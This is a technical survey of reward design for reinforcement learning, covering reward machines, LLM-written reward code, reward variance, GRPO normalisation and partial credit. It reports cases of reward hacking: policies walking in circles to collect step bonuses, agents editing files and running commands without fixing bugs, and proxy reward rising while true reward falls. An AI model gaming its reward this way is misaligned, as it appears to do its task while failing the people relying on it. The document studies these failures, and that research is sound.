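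A hierarchical method worked better on that task. It trains a separate policy for each transition of the automaton and gives it a bonus for completing that transition. But on the lap task it completed only about six laps, because each policy ran at full speed to its own point and overshot before it could turn round. A third method shapes the reward with potentials calculated from the automaton. This helped Q-learning in the grids but did not help in the continuous tasks.

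### What the automaton costs

The policy needs the automaton's state as an input, as well as the environment's. On a square between the coffee and the desk, the right move is towards the coffee in state A and towards the desk in state B, so a policy given only the square cannot choose correctly. Adding the automaton's state multiplies the number of situations to learn about. Reusing each step to make one update per automaton state makes up for much of this, but takes more computing time. In a simulation with moving balls by Toro Icarte and colleagues, learning ten tasks at once took about 23 hours with reuse and 3 hours without it.

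They also assumed that the labelling function never makes mistakes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied what happens when it does. In one of their tasks, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose a detector gives a square a 30% chance of containing gold. If the robot treats every dig there as independent evidence, its estimated chance of having gold after $k$ digs is $1-0.7^k$, which is 51% after two digs and 83% after five. The true chance stays at 30%, because digging again does not change what the square contains. Robots that used this calculation repeatedly dug in the same square.

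Treating the detector's best guess as certain caused different problems. The robot often dug at a nearby square with an estimated 60% chance of gold, found pyrite and went straight to the depot. In a driving task, the system often reversed through red lights. While it reversed, the light was outside the view of its forward-facing camera, so the detector did not register a violation.

In these experiments, the training reward came from the true events, and only the policy's information about the automaton was wrong. If the faulty detector had also calculated the reward, repeated digging would have earned more reward without producing more gold, which is reward hacking. Detector errors seem to be the cause, because in an earlier study of the mining task, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), every method was nearly optimal when the detector was perfect.

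Li and colleagues addressed this problem by training a network to estimate the automaton's state from the whole history, so that it could learn which errors tend to occur together. In all four test environments, this worked about as well as access to the true events. Training requires examples labelled with the correct automaton state, which may be hard to collect when some transitions are rare. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac and Nodari (2026) learned the automaton itself from noisy event labels. Their method performed about as well as hand-written automata.

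Language models can also help write the automaton. *ARM-FM* (2025) generates reward machines with large pretrained models, and *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from task descriptions in ordinary language.

### Reward code written by language models

A designer can also write the reward as a general program, with its own memory and access to any information the environment provides. Language models can now write such programs. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems that do this. Text2Reward writes reward code from a description of the task and a compact representation of the environment. Eureka searches over hundreds of candidate programs, testing them in fast parallel simulations and using the results to evolve new ones.

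Wang and colleagues wanted to know why such programs fail. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and writes a Python function that calculates the reward at each step.
2. A sandbox runs the function on dummy inputs. If it crashes, the model gets the error message and up to three more tries.
3. A policy trains on the reward for a short trial, which lasts 500 episodes in the grid tasks.
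4. Simple rules check the results. A high average reward with a success rate below 20% suggests that the policy is collecting reward without doing the task. If both are below 0.1, the added reward may be too weak.
5. The model receives its old code, the results and any warnings, and revises the function. Steps 2 to 5 can repeat up to three times.
6. A new policy trains from scratch on the final reward.

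They tested this on nine grid tasks and four simulated robots with PPO, a common policy gradient method, mostly using ten random seeds. The table gives average success rates at the end of training for five of the grid tasks. In DoorKey, for example, the system must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal.

| Task | Task reward only | First attempt at code | Revised code | Human-written reward |
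|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The code helped most when success was rare and the task had clear intermediate steps. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where the task reward alone worked fairly well, adding the code made results worse on average.

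Success varied widely between first attempts at a reward function. On DoorKey, Wang and colleagues trained policies on five reward functions with five seeds each. Differences between the functions accounted for about 96% of the variance in success, with an uncertainty interval of 66% to 100%.

The two recurring failures were misunderstandings of the environment, such as using the wrong number for an action, and "reward flooding", in which small, frequent rewards outweigh the reward for success. One DoorKey function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the policy learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. These functions did not have to take the safer, potential-based form.

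It is less clear that revision itself caused the improvement. Longer training does not explain the improvement, since first-attempt code reached only 58% on DoorKey with the same total number of episodes. When the model received the trial results but no information about common failures, the revised code reached 69% on DoorKey and 12% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common failures, without warnings about the particular function, raised these figures to 88% and 71%.

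A stricter comparison also gave the first attempt this kind of advice and a full description of the environment's interface. Three language models each wrote rewards for the two tasks. Revision raised average success in five of the six cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. First attempts by Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the three on KeyCorridor, already reached 91% success on DoorKey and 84% on KeyCorridor. Writing three functions and keeping the one that did best in a short trial was also competitive with revision. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better instructions and from testing more than one candidate.

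The warnings could also mislead the language model. Two of the simulated robots had to run or hop forwards, but these tasks had no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The combination of zero success and high average reward triggered the reward-hacking warning in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. For the hopping robot, training longer on the standard reward gave a return of 882, compared with 525 for the revised code with the same number of episodes.

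### Learning how much weight to give a designer's hints

This procedure has two levels. Training maximises the written reward, while the success rate is used to judge whether that reward was any good. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, had earlier turned a similar idea into a mathematical optimisation problem. The designer supplies a primary reward $r_p$, which defines the task, and an auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$, which contains hints. The method can multiply each by a learned weight, $w_p$ or $w_{\text{aux}}$, and add a further learned function $f$ of the state and action:

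$$r_{\text{mix}}=w_p\,r_p+w_{\text{aux}}\,r_{\text{aux}}+f$$ The inner level trains a policy on this combined reward with a discount factor $\gamma'$, which the method also learns. The outer level measures the resulting policy by the primary reward alone and looks for the settings that maximise

$$J_p(\pi)-\lambda\gamma'$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained policy, $J_p$ is its expected return under the primary reward, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on the discount factor. If the hints lead to worse policies, the outer level can reduce $w_{\text{aux}}$ to zero.

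Without the penalty, ignoring the hints could be as good a solution as any other. With a small discount factor, the policy is optimised mostly for immediate rewards, so it can do well on the task only if those rewards point to the right action. The penalty therefore favours informative rewards, not merely frequent ones. For example, a reward of −1 in every state except the goal is frequent but does not indicate which way to go.

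Gupta, Chandak and colleagues developed the method partly because potential shaping can make policy gradient estimates noisier. They report that their method consistently found high-performing policies in tests ranging from small problems to complex control tasks, even with misleading hints.

This protection covers only flaws in the hints. If none of the trained policies ever earns the primary reward, $J_p$ is zero for every choice of weights, so the outer level has no basis for choosing among them. If the primary reward is itself a flawed proxy, the method will search for weights that help the policy maximise it.

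## How the spread of scores determines the speed of policy gradient

Changing the weight on a designer's hints changes how far apart the scores of good and bad behaviour lie. Policy gradient responds to that distance as well as to the order of the scores. The usual measure of it for language models is the reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$ with average reward $J$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-J)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

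The right-hand side is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. This variance depends on the policy as well as the reward function, because the policy supplies the answers. The same reward function can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

### Two answers and the gap between them

Suppose a policy has one logit per answer. Raising the logit of answer $a$ slightly raises $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers the probability of every other answer $b$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the slope of the expected reward:

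$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_a}=\pi(a)\,r(a)-\pi(a)\sum_b\pi(b)\,r(b)=\pi(a)\big[r(a)-J\big]$$

The bracket is the answer's advantage, so this is the product of probability and advantage described earlier.

Suppose a policy gives answer A with probability 0.98 and a better answer B with probability 0.02. If A scores 0 and B scores 1, the average score is 0.02 and the gradient for B's logit is $0.02\times0.98=0.0196$. If B scores only 0.1, the average score is 0.002 and the gradient is 0.00196. Both reward functions rank the answers correctly, but with exact gradients and a step size of 1, the policy needs about 30 steps to reach even odds when B scores 1 and about 285 when B scores 0.1.

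Multiplying the second function's scores by ten would remove the difference. But suppose there is also an answer C, which scores 1 and is given by the policy once in a million attempts. The scores already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling them to that range changes nothing. B's gradient is still about 0.00196, and C's is about 0.000001. A language model has a vast number of possible answers, and a reward model's highest and lowest scores can easily belong to answers that the policy almost never gives.

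### A bound on the gradient

With one logit per answer, the squared length of the gradient is the sum of $\pi(a)^2[r(a)-J]^2$ over all answers. This cannot exceed the sum of $\pi(a)[r(a)-J]^2$, which is the reward variance, so the gradient is never longer than the standard deviation of the reward.

In a language model, all answers share the same parameters. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar bound for this case:

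$$\|\nabla J\|\le 6\,L\,\kappa\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward for the prompt, $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish even when the policy is doing badly.

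The exponent is not essential. The gradient is the average of $(r-J)\nabla\log\pi$, and the length of $\nabla\log\pi$ is at most $\sqrt2L\kappa$, so the gradient's length is at most $\sqrt2L\kappa\sigma$. This bound is tighter and has the same form as the one in *Goldilocks RL* for pass-or-fail rewards.

Supervised training does not have this weakness. It raises the log-probability of the right answer, and the gradient of that log-probability with respect to B's logit is $1-0.02=0.98$, 50 times the policy gradient even with the wide gap.

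### Evidence from small, old models

In the same 2023 paper, Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They used GPT-2 and T5-base, small models from 2019 and 2020. In three of the datasets, the models' answers to many inputs had a low average reward with almost no spread, because the models often continued the input text instead of doing the task.

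Reinforcement learning changed the average reward on these inputs less than on others. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about texts, the correlation between an input's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its average reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised training.

Poor exploration could also explain this result, because a policy that never samples a good answer has nothing to reinforce. To rule this out, the team built classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, the network had not learned to give that label. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training succeeded quickly.

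On NarrativeQA, the usual adjustments did not raise the training reward above the 0.101 reached with default settings. The adjustments tested were three higher learning rates, three higher sampling temperatures and three strengths of a bonus for randomness. Supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.537. On some datasets, supervised training with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised stage.

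These figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is today. Developers now usually start reinforcement learning from models that already follow instructions, which removes the main cause found in GRUE. However, prompts on which every answer fails are still common in mathematics and coding.

### How long training must take

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, since it could grow quickly after a few steps. In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient. They proved that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

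$$\text{constant}\times\Big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

When the steps are small, time here means the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the sensitivity of the network. The bound uses the variance of the proxy reward, but it applies to improvement in any reward, including the true one.

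For a single prompt with no KL penalty, the exponent follows from four steps. Here $v$ is the variance and $v_0$ is its initial value.

1. The parameters move at a speed equal to the length of the gradient. By the 2023 bound, this is at most a constant times $v^{1/3}$.
2. The slope of the variance itself is the average of $(r-J)^2\nabla\log\pi$, which is at most a constant times $v$.
3. The variance therefore grows no faster than $Cv^{4/3}$ for some constant $C$.
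4. Solving this inequality shows that $v$ stays below eight times $v_0$ until at least time $1.5/(Cv_0^{1/3})$.

While the variance stays that low, moving the parameters any fixed distance takes time of order $v_0^{-1/3}$. Neither the proxy nor the true reward can change much until the parameters have moved.

A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long, and the actual slowdown can be greater. Narrowing the gap between A and B from 1 to 0.1 cut the variance by a factor of 100. The theorem guarantees only a 4.6-fold slowdown for that drop, but training took nearly ten times as long.

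The theorem does not guarantee fast training when the variance is high. *MMR1* (Leng, Wang et al., 2025) does prove that, with a small enough step size, one step on a prompt raises its expected reward by at least an amount proportional to the variance of that reward. But the proof assumes that the squared length of the gradient is at least some constant times the variance, and that constant can be tiny. If a policy with one logit per answer has 1,000 equally likely answers, half of them correct, the variance is 0.25 but the squared length of the gradient is only 0.00025. Real networks may do better because one change to a shared parameter can raise the probability of many correct answers at once.

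### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow

Ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the gaps between scores, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can have arbitrarily low reward variance. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes policy gradient take arbitrarily long to raise true reward by a given amount.

They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can train a policy quickly. The model gives the top score to one good answer and low scores to all others, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Yet the time the policy takes to improve is at most of the order of one divided by the good answer's starting probability. Training is fast because the few pairs the model orders correctly are those that include the good answer. A more general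 version of the theorem allows almost any pair of accuracies for the slow and the fast model, so accuracy alone does not determine which one trains a policy faster.

These comparisons assume exact gradients and one logit per answer, and they apply only to policy gradient. Best-of-N sampling generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters in that case, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

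### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the true reward so they could measure accuracy and improvement exactly.

They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs from the starting policy and answer pairs from the dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the true reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserved the ranking of answers to each prompt. Shrinking the scores on all prompts equally would have had no effect, because they rescaled every reward function to the same overall standard deviation before training.

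| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

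The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the five learned proxies worked better than training on the true reward itself, which had a lower variance than any of them. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and in some cases fell, which is reward hacking. The accurate models also reached a given level of true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

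Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.283 with that gain. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940.

Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers fall together from the top of the table to the bottom, so comparing those five cannot distinguish the effect of one from the effect of the other. Most of the evidence that distinguishes them comes from the artificial sixth model, so the negative figure does not mean that accuracy does harm.

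Results with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model were weaker. In four variations of the experiment, variance still predicted the gain in proxy reward, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.94, but its correlation with the gain in true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. The evidence that variance speeds up gains in proxy reward is therefore stronger than the evidence that it speeds up gains in true reward.

### Why the best reward model depends on the starting policy

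Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good. One reward model gives a high score only to the first answer, and another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that often gives the first answer and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the other. The result is reversed for a policy that often gives the second answer and almost never the first. Razin and colleagues turn this example into a theorem in which all the starting policies have the same expected true reward.

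They then tested four public reward models on six starting policies. The first four policies in the table had supervised training on UltraFeedback, and the last two were Meta's instruction-tuned versions of Llama. The numbers are gains in true reward after two epochs.

| Starting policy | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 |
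| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.140 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.096 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best for Llama-3.2-1B but had the lowest average for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. Some other differences, including the near-tie for Pythia-1B, are within the variation between runs. When the team repeated three of the rows with a different policy gradient method, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on Llama-3.2-1B, so the best reward model may also depend on the training method.

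A reward model whose scores have high variance can still produce little gain in true reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward each time. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' own answers, and it gave the smallest gain in true reward for four of the six policies. For Pythia-2.8B, the proxy reward rose by 0.583 and the true reward by only 0.094.

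### What normalisation can repair

Modern training rescales gradients automatically, which partly compensates for small gaps between scores. How much it compensates depends on what the rescaling divides by.

Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If every reward shrinks by the same factor, Adam largely cancels the change. But Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, so it preserves the relative contributions of the prompts within it. If scores differ by 1 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, the second contributes about a tenth as much to the batch's gradient. The experiments on GRUE used Adam and still had vanishing gradients.

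Multiplying all the rewards by a large number has the same limitation. It can also increase the noise in the gradient estimate, which may already outweigh the signal when the variance of the rewards is low. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that this scaling did not change their results.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models to reason, rescales each prompt separately. It samples a group of $G$ answers and computes the advantage of answer $i$ as

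$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

In the example with A and B, the scores in a large group have a standard deviation of 0.14 when they are 0 and 1, and 0.014 when they are 0 and 0.1. Dividing by it gives B's logit a gradient of 0.14 in both cases. The rare answer C affects this only if it appears in the group. GRPO would also undo the compression in the Pythia experiment, because the division cancels the factor of 0.001. That experiment used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers but does not divide by the standard deviation. The slow training of the compressed model is therefore evidence about methods without this division.

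The division cannot make all prompts equally informative. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact update for pass-or-fail rewards when $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct:

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the correct answers and $\bar s_-$ is the average over the incorrect ones. Without the division, the factor would be $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight, the factor is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a single success, compared with 0.25 and 0.11 without the division. The even split still has the larger factor, but the division reduces the ratio between the two from 2.3 to 1.5.

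Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective, so it is itself a choice of reward representation. Bay and Yearick note that, for large groups, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$, the chance of success. Raising $p$ from 1% to 5% increases a prompt's term in this average by 0.25, while raising it from 50% to 60% increases the term by only 0.20, although the second change produces more correct answers.

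### When the division helps

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, explain GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards as an adaptive step size. They prove, in a simplified model, that the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most a constant times its reward variance. On a prompt with low variance, the slope changes slowly, so a larger step is safe.

One experiment compared three versions of the same training: dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch, and not dividing. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the harder part of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, final accuracy was 87.1% with per-prompt division, 85.3% with batch division and 84.2% with no division. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems, the corresponding figures of 85.9%,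 85.4% and 86.1% were too close to tell apart. By then, few prompts still produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, and those that did had similar success rates.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can do harm when the scores come from a learned reward model. In a group of two answers, it turns the advantages into +1 and −1 however large the gap between their scores, so the policy learns as strongly from a gap of 0.1 as from a gap of 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer only 52% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

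*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generation. Two widely used reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give almost identical scores to images made from the same prompt. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of these scores magnifies meaningless differences. The paper argues that training then optimises for those differences, so the score keeps rising while image quality gets worse. A flat reward can mean that the reward model cannot tell the answers apart, and rescaling does not add the missing information.

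### Groups with identical scores

If all answers in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) sets these advantages to zero, as is conventional, so the group contributes nothing to the reward gradient. *ExTra* (2026) points out that any KL penalty still applies. On such a prompt, the only remaining gradient pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

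With pass-or-fail rewards, a group often gives no signal because its attempts all pass or all fail. For a success rate $p$ and a group of size $G$, the chance of this is $p^G+(1-p)^G$, which is 85% for a success rate of 2% and a group of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts at each. With groups of eight, 44% of prompts would give no gradient. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17% but require eight times as many attempts.

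Learned reward models rarely give exactly equal scores, so their groups seldom fall silent. Their typical problem is the magnified noise described above.

Several methods try to avoid wasting computation on silent groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists some of them:

- DAPO discards silent groups and samples other prompts until the batch is full.
- GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them before generating any answers.
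- RL-ZVP builds advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token, so a silent group still produces an update, though not one based on differences in reward.

Bay and Yearick compared DAPO's approach with GRPO in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with a single parameter. DAPO improved the hardest prompts fastest but had to generate 3.5 times as many samples. GRPO brought the hardest quarter of prompts to an average success rate of 99%, compared with 88% for the version without division.

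Prompts can also be chosen by their estimated spread. Ge and colleagues kept a running estimate of each prompt's standard deviation and sampled prompts in proportion to it. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, where the choice of normalisation made no clear difference, this sampling method reached 87.1%, compared with 86.1% for the best of the other three versions. Leng and colleagues use a similar score that also favours prompts with varied reasoning, and fill part of each batch at random so that training still covers the whole dataset. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends the idea from pass-or-fail tasks to instruction following, where a rubric gives graded scores.

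Choosing prompts focuses training on problems where the scores already differ. It doesn't help with problems that the policy always fails, and Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on 4% of the problems in Big-Math. Progress on those problems requires either a policy that sometimes succeeds, perhaps after some supervised training, or a reward that distinguishes between failures.

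## Partial credit and step-by-step rewards

A reward that gives partial credit can score some failures higher than others. Suppose a policy writes eight programs for a task with ten tests. One program passes seven tests and the others pass two each. A pass-or-fail reward scores all eight at 0, so the group produces no gradient. If the reward is instead the fraction of tests passed, the average is 0.26. The best program then has an advantage of 0.44 and each of the others has −0.06, so the policy can learn from the group even though every program failed.

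Such groups can make up most of a run. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem and a pass-or-fail reward. In about 70% of steps, the reward and the loss were both exactly zero. Verma almost stopped the run, but on the mixed steps the average reward was 0.48 and the model was learning steadily. Zero-reward steps waste computing time but do not necessarily prevent progress. Partial credit matters more when there are no mixed groups, as in an earlier run Verma did on a task far beyond the model's ability, where the reward stayed at 0.000 for all 156 steps.

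### What the extra gradient points at

Partial credit needs a measure of closeness to the goal, and some measures are much better than others. If the task is to find an object in a picture, the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one is almost the goal itself. With a numerical answer, being close may mean little, since badly flawed reasoning can also end near the right number. For short text answers, a common measure is F1, which scores word overlap with a reference answer. When Verma trained a search agent with F1 as the reward, the reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

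The failed bug-fixing run described earlier had a similar problem. Almost every attempt failed the tests, so Verma added bonuses for things like output length, the number of commands run and producing a code change. This eliminated groups in which every attempt scored zero, so the policy had a gradient again. But the policy could increase its reward by editing more files and running more commands, without repairing anything. Average reward was about 0.20 at step 16 and 0.18 at step 146.

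Verma concludes that the bonuses rewarded activity instead of repair. That is plausible, but the run does not isolate the cause. The bonuses were introduced along with a change in how the loss averaged over tokens, and Verma also blames the model's size, the small set of about 280 tasks and the single final score.

Bonuses for format carry the same risk. If a mathematics reward adds a few points for putting the answer in a box, a model that cannot solve the problems can still learn to box wrong answers. Verma recommends multiplying the format score by the correctness score rather than adding them, so that a wrong answer gets no points for format. But this brings back the original difficulty, because every score is zero when every answer is wrong.

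### How a mediocre answer crowds out the best one

Partial credit can slow learning even when it measures the true reward perfectly, because the policy can settle on a second-best option that is already likely, as in Mei and Osband's example. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a policy with five possible answers, each with its own logit. The best answer earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and the other three earn −1. In one version, the starting probabilities are 5% for the best answer, 50% for the mediocre one and 15% for each of the others.

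The average reward at the start is $0.05+0.4-0.45=0$, so the best answer has an advantage of 1 and the mediocre one has an advantage of 0.8. Multiplying each by its probability gives the slopes of the logits:

| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Slope of its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Each bad answer | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 |

The mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's. Under softmax, an answer's probability rises only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average, which here rises at 0.135. The best answer's logit rises at only 0.05, so its probability falls even though it has the highest advantage.

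As the mediocre answer takes up most of the probability, the average reward approaches 0.8 and every slope shrinks. Under these equations, with the step size of 0.1 that Shang and colleagues used, the best answer's probability drops from 5% to about 0.02% before it starts to recover. The best answer takes more than 300,000 steps to catch up with the mediocre one.

Suppose the proxy reward gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The average reward starts at −0.9, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.9 and every other answer has a negative advantage. The best answer gains probability from the first step and reaches 50% in about 100 steps. Although the proxy scores the mediocre answer incorrectly, training on the proxy raises the true reward far sooner.

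Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Let $p$ be the best answer's starting probability. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If the mediocre answer starts out much more likely than the best one, its logit grows faster, and the best answer loses probability.
2. This continues until the probability left for all other answers is at most of order $p^{14/13}$.
3. Near such a concentrated policy the gradient almost vanishes, so escaping takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$.
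4. If the mediocre answer gets a low reward instead, the policy moves straight to the best answer in time of at most order $p^{-1}$.

As $p$ shrinks, the difference between the two times grows without limit, but their ratio grows much more slowly in these bounds. Reducing $p$ by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the guaranteed minimum time with a mediocre reward by about 1,700 and the maximum time without it by 1,000.

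The theorem assumes exact gradients, a single prompt, and a small combined starting probability for the bad answers, at most 8% for these rewards. In the demonstration they start at 35% to 45%, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test the bound. The same stall appeared when training used sampled answers instead of exact gradients.

In the version above, the reward variance at the start of training is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the faster proxy, so low initial variance does not explain the stall. The true reward loses its variance during training, as the policy settles on one answer. Someone choosing between the two reward functions by their variance before training would therefore pick the wrong one.

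### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort the errors of a proxy reward by their effect on the true reward:

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful | Maximising the proxy can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad answer gets a middling score and starts out more likely than the best one | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
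| An answer gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average | Usually benign | The answer does not attract probability |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives has a wrong score | Benign for a time | Its contribution to the gradient is tiny |
| A mediocre answer gets a low score and starts out more likely than the best one | Can be beneficial | The policy does not stall on it |

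Scoring an answer too low is not benign if it is the best answer, because the proxy then doesn't push the policy towards it. For errors on rare answers, the guarantee weakens exponentially with training time. Suppose each answer has its own logit and the proxy is wrong by at most 1. The mis-scored answers must then start with a combined probability below about one in a million to keep the policy, after one unit of training time, within one percentage point of the one that the true reward would produce. An exploit that is rare at first can therefore still matter in a long training run.

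The effect of an error also depends on how similar the answers are, because answers share parameters in a neural network. Shang and colleagues represent each answer $y$ by a vector of features $\phi(y)$ and let its logit be the inner product of $\phi(y)$ with the parameters. The logit then changes at the rate

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

where the sum runs over all answers $z$, including $y$ itself. If the best and the mediocre answer have a positive inner product, learning the mediocre one pushes the best one up too. If the inner product is negative, learning the mediocre answer pushes the best one down, which lengthens the delay. In some cases the policy then never reaches the best answer, even though parameters that would produce it exist.

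The advice reverses when the answers are very similar. Under certain conditions on the features, rewarding the mediocre answer does not cause a long stall, while giving it a low score can permanently prevent the policy from reaching the best answer. For example, a nearly correct proof may share most of its features with a correct one, so giving it a low score would also make the correct one less likely. Partial credit helps when a partly correct answer is a step towards the fully correct one, but can hurt when the two are alternatives.

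### Half credit for one of two instructions

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Both instructions came from IFBench, a collection of instructions that a program can check. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the answer followed, while the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. They trained the model using GRPO for 1,000 steps, with 96 answers per prompt.

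In one dataset, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. At the start of training, the model followed the verb instruction much more often than the alphabet one. It learned only the verb instruction when the reward gave half credit for following one of the two, but could learn both when the reward was all-or-nothing. In another dataset, the response had to contain exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The model started with similar success rates on both instructions and learned both under either reward.

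Comparing answers within sampled groups makes it even harder for the model to move beyond partial credit. Once all 96 answers follow the easy instruction and none follows the hard one, they all score 0.5, and the group provides no training signal, just as if they had all scored 0.

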